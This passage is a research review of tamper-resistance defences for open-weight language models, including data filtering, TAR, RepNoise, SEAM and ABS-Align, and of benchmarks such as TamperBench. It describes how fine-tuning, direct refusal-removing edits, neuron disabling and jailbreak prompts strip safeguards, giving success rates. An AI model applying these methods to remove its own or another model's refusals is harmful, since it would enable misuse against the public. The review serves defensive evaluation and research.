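A filtered model can also use dangerous information that an attacker puts in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right document could read it without a model's help. This argument is weaker for a very capable model, which might help a novice find and understand the document.

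The headline figures for filtering also come from a narrow set of tests. The models were small, had no training as assistants and answered only multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues designed the attacks on their own defence and acknowledge that stronger ones probably exist. Developers have to choose filtering before pretraining, so filtering cannot protect an existing model.

### Why early claims failed

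Qi and colleagues reran the published tests of RepNoise and TAR in late 2024, using only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to resist, and found that neither was as durable as its developers had reported.

RepNoise's test code always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tried, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR, two of which had originally failed completely. The most successful run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's.

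Running each attack once is misleading because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The defences also depended on details of the attacker's training. TAR worked partly by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, so that the attacker's own training damaged the model. Attackers could avoid this with small, ordinary changes to their training settings. TAR's developers had reported that some kinds of low-rank fine-tuning got past the defence, but Qi and colleagues note that the developers' security claims did not emphasise this.

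The training had also hidden some of the knowledge instead of removing it. The first public TAR model scored no better than chance on the biosecurity questions in the standard version of WMDP, but it scored over 45% when the same questions came in its usual chat format and graders read its full answers. The models whose unlearned knowledge returned after compression had a similar weakness.

TAR's developers released a second version that fixed this problem, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. Its score on the multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell by only about 11 points, so that test did not reveal most of the damage. The second version also complied with 32.2% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 22.2%, because training it to forget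 one dangerous subject had weakened its refusals on others.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tried to avoid these mistakes by testing every model in the same way. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking.

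Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one by updating all the weights and the other by training a low-rank correction. Two more did the same with harmful data, and a fifth used harmful data in other languages. Three trained the model to respond to particular jailbreaks, and the last altered its internal activity without changing its weights.

Hossain and colleagues ran an automatic search over 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its original value. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the limit on lost ability, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that complied with almost any request but could not have been much help,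 because its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though less so. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so larger models do not seem to be safer.

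The assistant versions of these models were not consistently more or less resistant to tampering than their base models. In the Qwen3 family, the assistants usually ended up less harmful. Across the deliberately harmful attacks, Qwen3-4B's harmfulness score averaged 0.76 and its base model's averaged 0.84, though their worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. In the Llama-3 family, the assistants usually ended up more harmful, especially the smallest. After tampering, Llama assistants and base models refused about equally often, but the assistants gave better answers. This would be expected if fine-tuning removes an assistant's refusals and leaves its skills. Developers therefore cannot assume that assistant training makes a model more resistant, and need to test both versions.

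The published defences helped very little. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but the model defended with it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from not following the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, reduced the average damage from harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average damage from harmful attacks.

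Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Four left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others ruined the Llama models' general abilities without making them safe.

These results cover only defences meant to preserve refusals. *TamperBench* did not test data filtering, so no one has yet searched as broadly for attacks on it. StrongREJECT scores also do not show whether a harmful answer would work in practice.

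TAR also did poorly under a different scoring method. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, because a model that withstands 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up the same. It multiplied safety by capability at each point, then averaged the products. TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of eleven models, while an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316.

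TAR's safety score, the share of hazardous questions the model got wrong, was very high at 0.917, but probably because the model often failed to give a valid answer rather than because it was safer. Guessing among the four options would score only 0.75. The best defended model, which used latent adversarial training, scored 0.321. Its lead of 0.005 over the undefended model means little, because each test had only 100 questions and the baseline was a slightly different version of Llama.

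### Simpler attacks and two proposed remedies

Defences that focus on fine-tuning can leave models open to easier attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, against two well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

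The more effective of the two methods edits a model directly so that it refuses less. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR, both built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures count a request as answered if any of many variants of the edit worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. TAR's advantage did not hold in another experiment with the same base model and test set, where the figure for TAR was 83%.

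Kuo and colleagues conclude that the defences suppressed harmful behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. An attacker who only wants knowledge the model already has does not need to train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, since people who run a model themselves can often get what they want more easily by other means.

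Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) extends TAR's idea to direct edits. During training, it simulates an edit, measures how well the edited model would produce harmful text, and adjusts the original to make that harder. In a small Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of direct edits from 93% to 49%, but raised wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. TAR alone cut the success rate of fine-tuning from 76.6% to 50.4% and of direct edits from 99% to 83%. Adding ART to TAR, the best combination tested, lowered these rates further, to 43.0% and 67%.

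Direct edits work partly because safety training can leave refusals dependent on a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, November 2026) proposes a method, ABS-Align, that spreads refusals more widely. It finds the neurons most closely tied to refusing, then trains the model on examples of preferred and rejected answers while switching those neurons off a few at a time, starting with the most important, so that other parts of the network have to take over. The original neurons are switched back on at the end.

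The table shows harmfulness on StrongREJECT after an attack that disables the neurons responsible for refusals, and the average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak prompt.

| Model | Neuron attack, original | Neuron attack, ABS-Align | Jailbreak prompts, original | Jailbreak prompts, ABS-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 53.1% | 33.0% |
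| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 68.8% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 48.3% | 17.8% |

The training included no jailbreak prompts, so the improvement against them is encouraging. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko switched off random neurons instead, Gemma's score against the neuron attack was 0.50, so much of the effect comes from choosing the right neurons. ABS-Align had little effect on most tests of ability, and no model wrongly refused more than 4% of a set of harmless requests. An attacker who knew about the defence and disabled three times as many neurons did only somewhat better, with scores between 0.25 and 0.39.

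But Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test fine-tuning, and ABS-Align does not remove knowledge. Spreading refusals more widely might not hinder an attacker who retrains the whole network, the kind of attack that defeated the defences in *TamperBench*.

### Whether a higher cost still helps

Defenders can reply that a breakable safeguard may be worth having. Qi and colleagues accept that the methods they broke may still hinder some attackers and could improve. They also count protection against accidental damage as progress, provided developers say clearly that this is what they offer.

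*TamperBench* supports this more modest aim. Hossain and colleagues limited one of the fine-tuning attacks to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences against it. Harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B with a defence called Booster, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of TAR. Under the full attack, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every version of these defences. The defences may therefore protect an honest business whose data contains a few bad examples, but they don't stop a determined attacker.

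When developers filter a model's training data, attackers may find good training material harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they admit that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, but they don't know how the quality of the data affects the result.

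This reply is weak because only one person has to pay to remove a safeguard. If removal costs $50,000 and 10,000 people download the altered copy, the cost is $5 per user, and the users pay none of it. People readily share altered models, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of them. Raising the cost therefore delays tampering after a release and excludes some groups, but it doesn't protect each copy separately. Even a weak defence can still help each customer avoid removing a safeguard by accident, because one customer's mistake doesn't spread to the others.

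This favours filtering out the most dangerous knowledge, where a delay is valuable and few people could supply the missing information. It is a weaker argument for defending refusals, which attackers can remove without specialist knowledge.

### Resistance to legitimate correction

A model that resists harmful changes may also resist good ones. Training data doesn't prove who is using it or why, so a safeguard in the weights cannot distinguish an attacker from a hospital that wants the model to discuss overdoses frankly with its doctors. Phone makers solve this problem with signing keys, which show that a software update is authorized, but resistance trained into a model's weights has no equivalent check.

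The developer can avoid this problem by keeping an unprotected copy and correcting that. The objection matters more for people who have only the published weights, particularly if the developer has made a mistake and is unwilling or no longer around to fix it. Removing elasticity would raise the same difficulty, because a model that no longer drifted away from good training would presumably retain the effects of bad training too.

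SEAM shows how the conflict could arise. Let g be the gradient of a new task, the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the model's error on that task fastest, and let g₀ be the gradient for ordinary tasks. A small training step of size η moves the weights by −ηg, which changes the error on ordinary tasks by about

−η⟨g, g₀⟩,

where ⟨g, g₀⟩ is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. SEAM trains the model so that harmful tasks have gradients opposed to g₀. If η is 0.1 and ⟨g, g₀⟩ is −2, a step towards harmful behaviour raises the error on ordinary tasks by 0.2, and the model gets worse at everything.

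A legitimate correction would trigger the same damage if its gradient resembled that of a harmful task. Training a model to talk to doctors about overdoses might trigger it, while training it to draft contracts probably wouldn't. This risk is inferred from SEAM's design, because Kuo and colleagues tested it against attacks but didn't test it with legitimate corrections.

TAR provides more direct evidence that protection can affect more than its target. Its second version could not explain microbiology, so a biology teacher would have had to retrain it on biology, which it was built to resist. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model has a related drawback, because it obstructs legitimate researchers as well as attackers when they supply a paper on the restricted subject.

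Filtering does not actively oppose correction, but it makes retraining equally hard for everyone. If 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject are not enough for an attacker, they are not enough for a vaccine laboratory either. The laboratory can, however, supply the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could give only trusted users access to a database on the restricted subject. The model's ability to use information in the prompt, which is filtering's main weakness in an open-weight model, would then be useful, because the provider could check who was asking. Open weights come with no such check.

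For refusals, the conflict is still mostly hypothetical, because determined retraining defeats every defence in *TamperBench*. It will become more serious if the defences improve. Developers could measure it by reporting how many training steps it takes to remove each protected model's safeguard, and how many it takes to teach the model something harmless in a neighbouring subject. If the attack took 10,000 steps and the harmless lesson took 200, the defence would be fairly selective. If both took 10,000, the defence would only have made the model harder to change.
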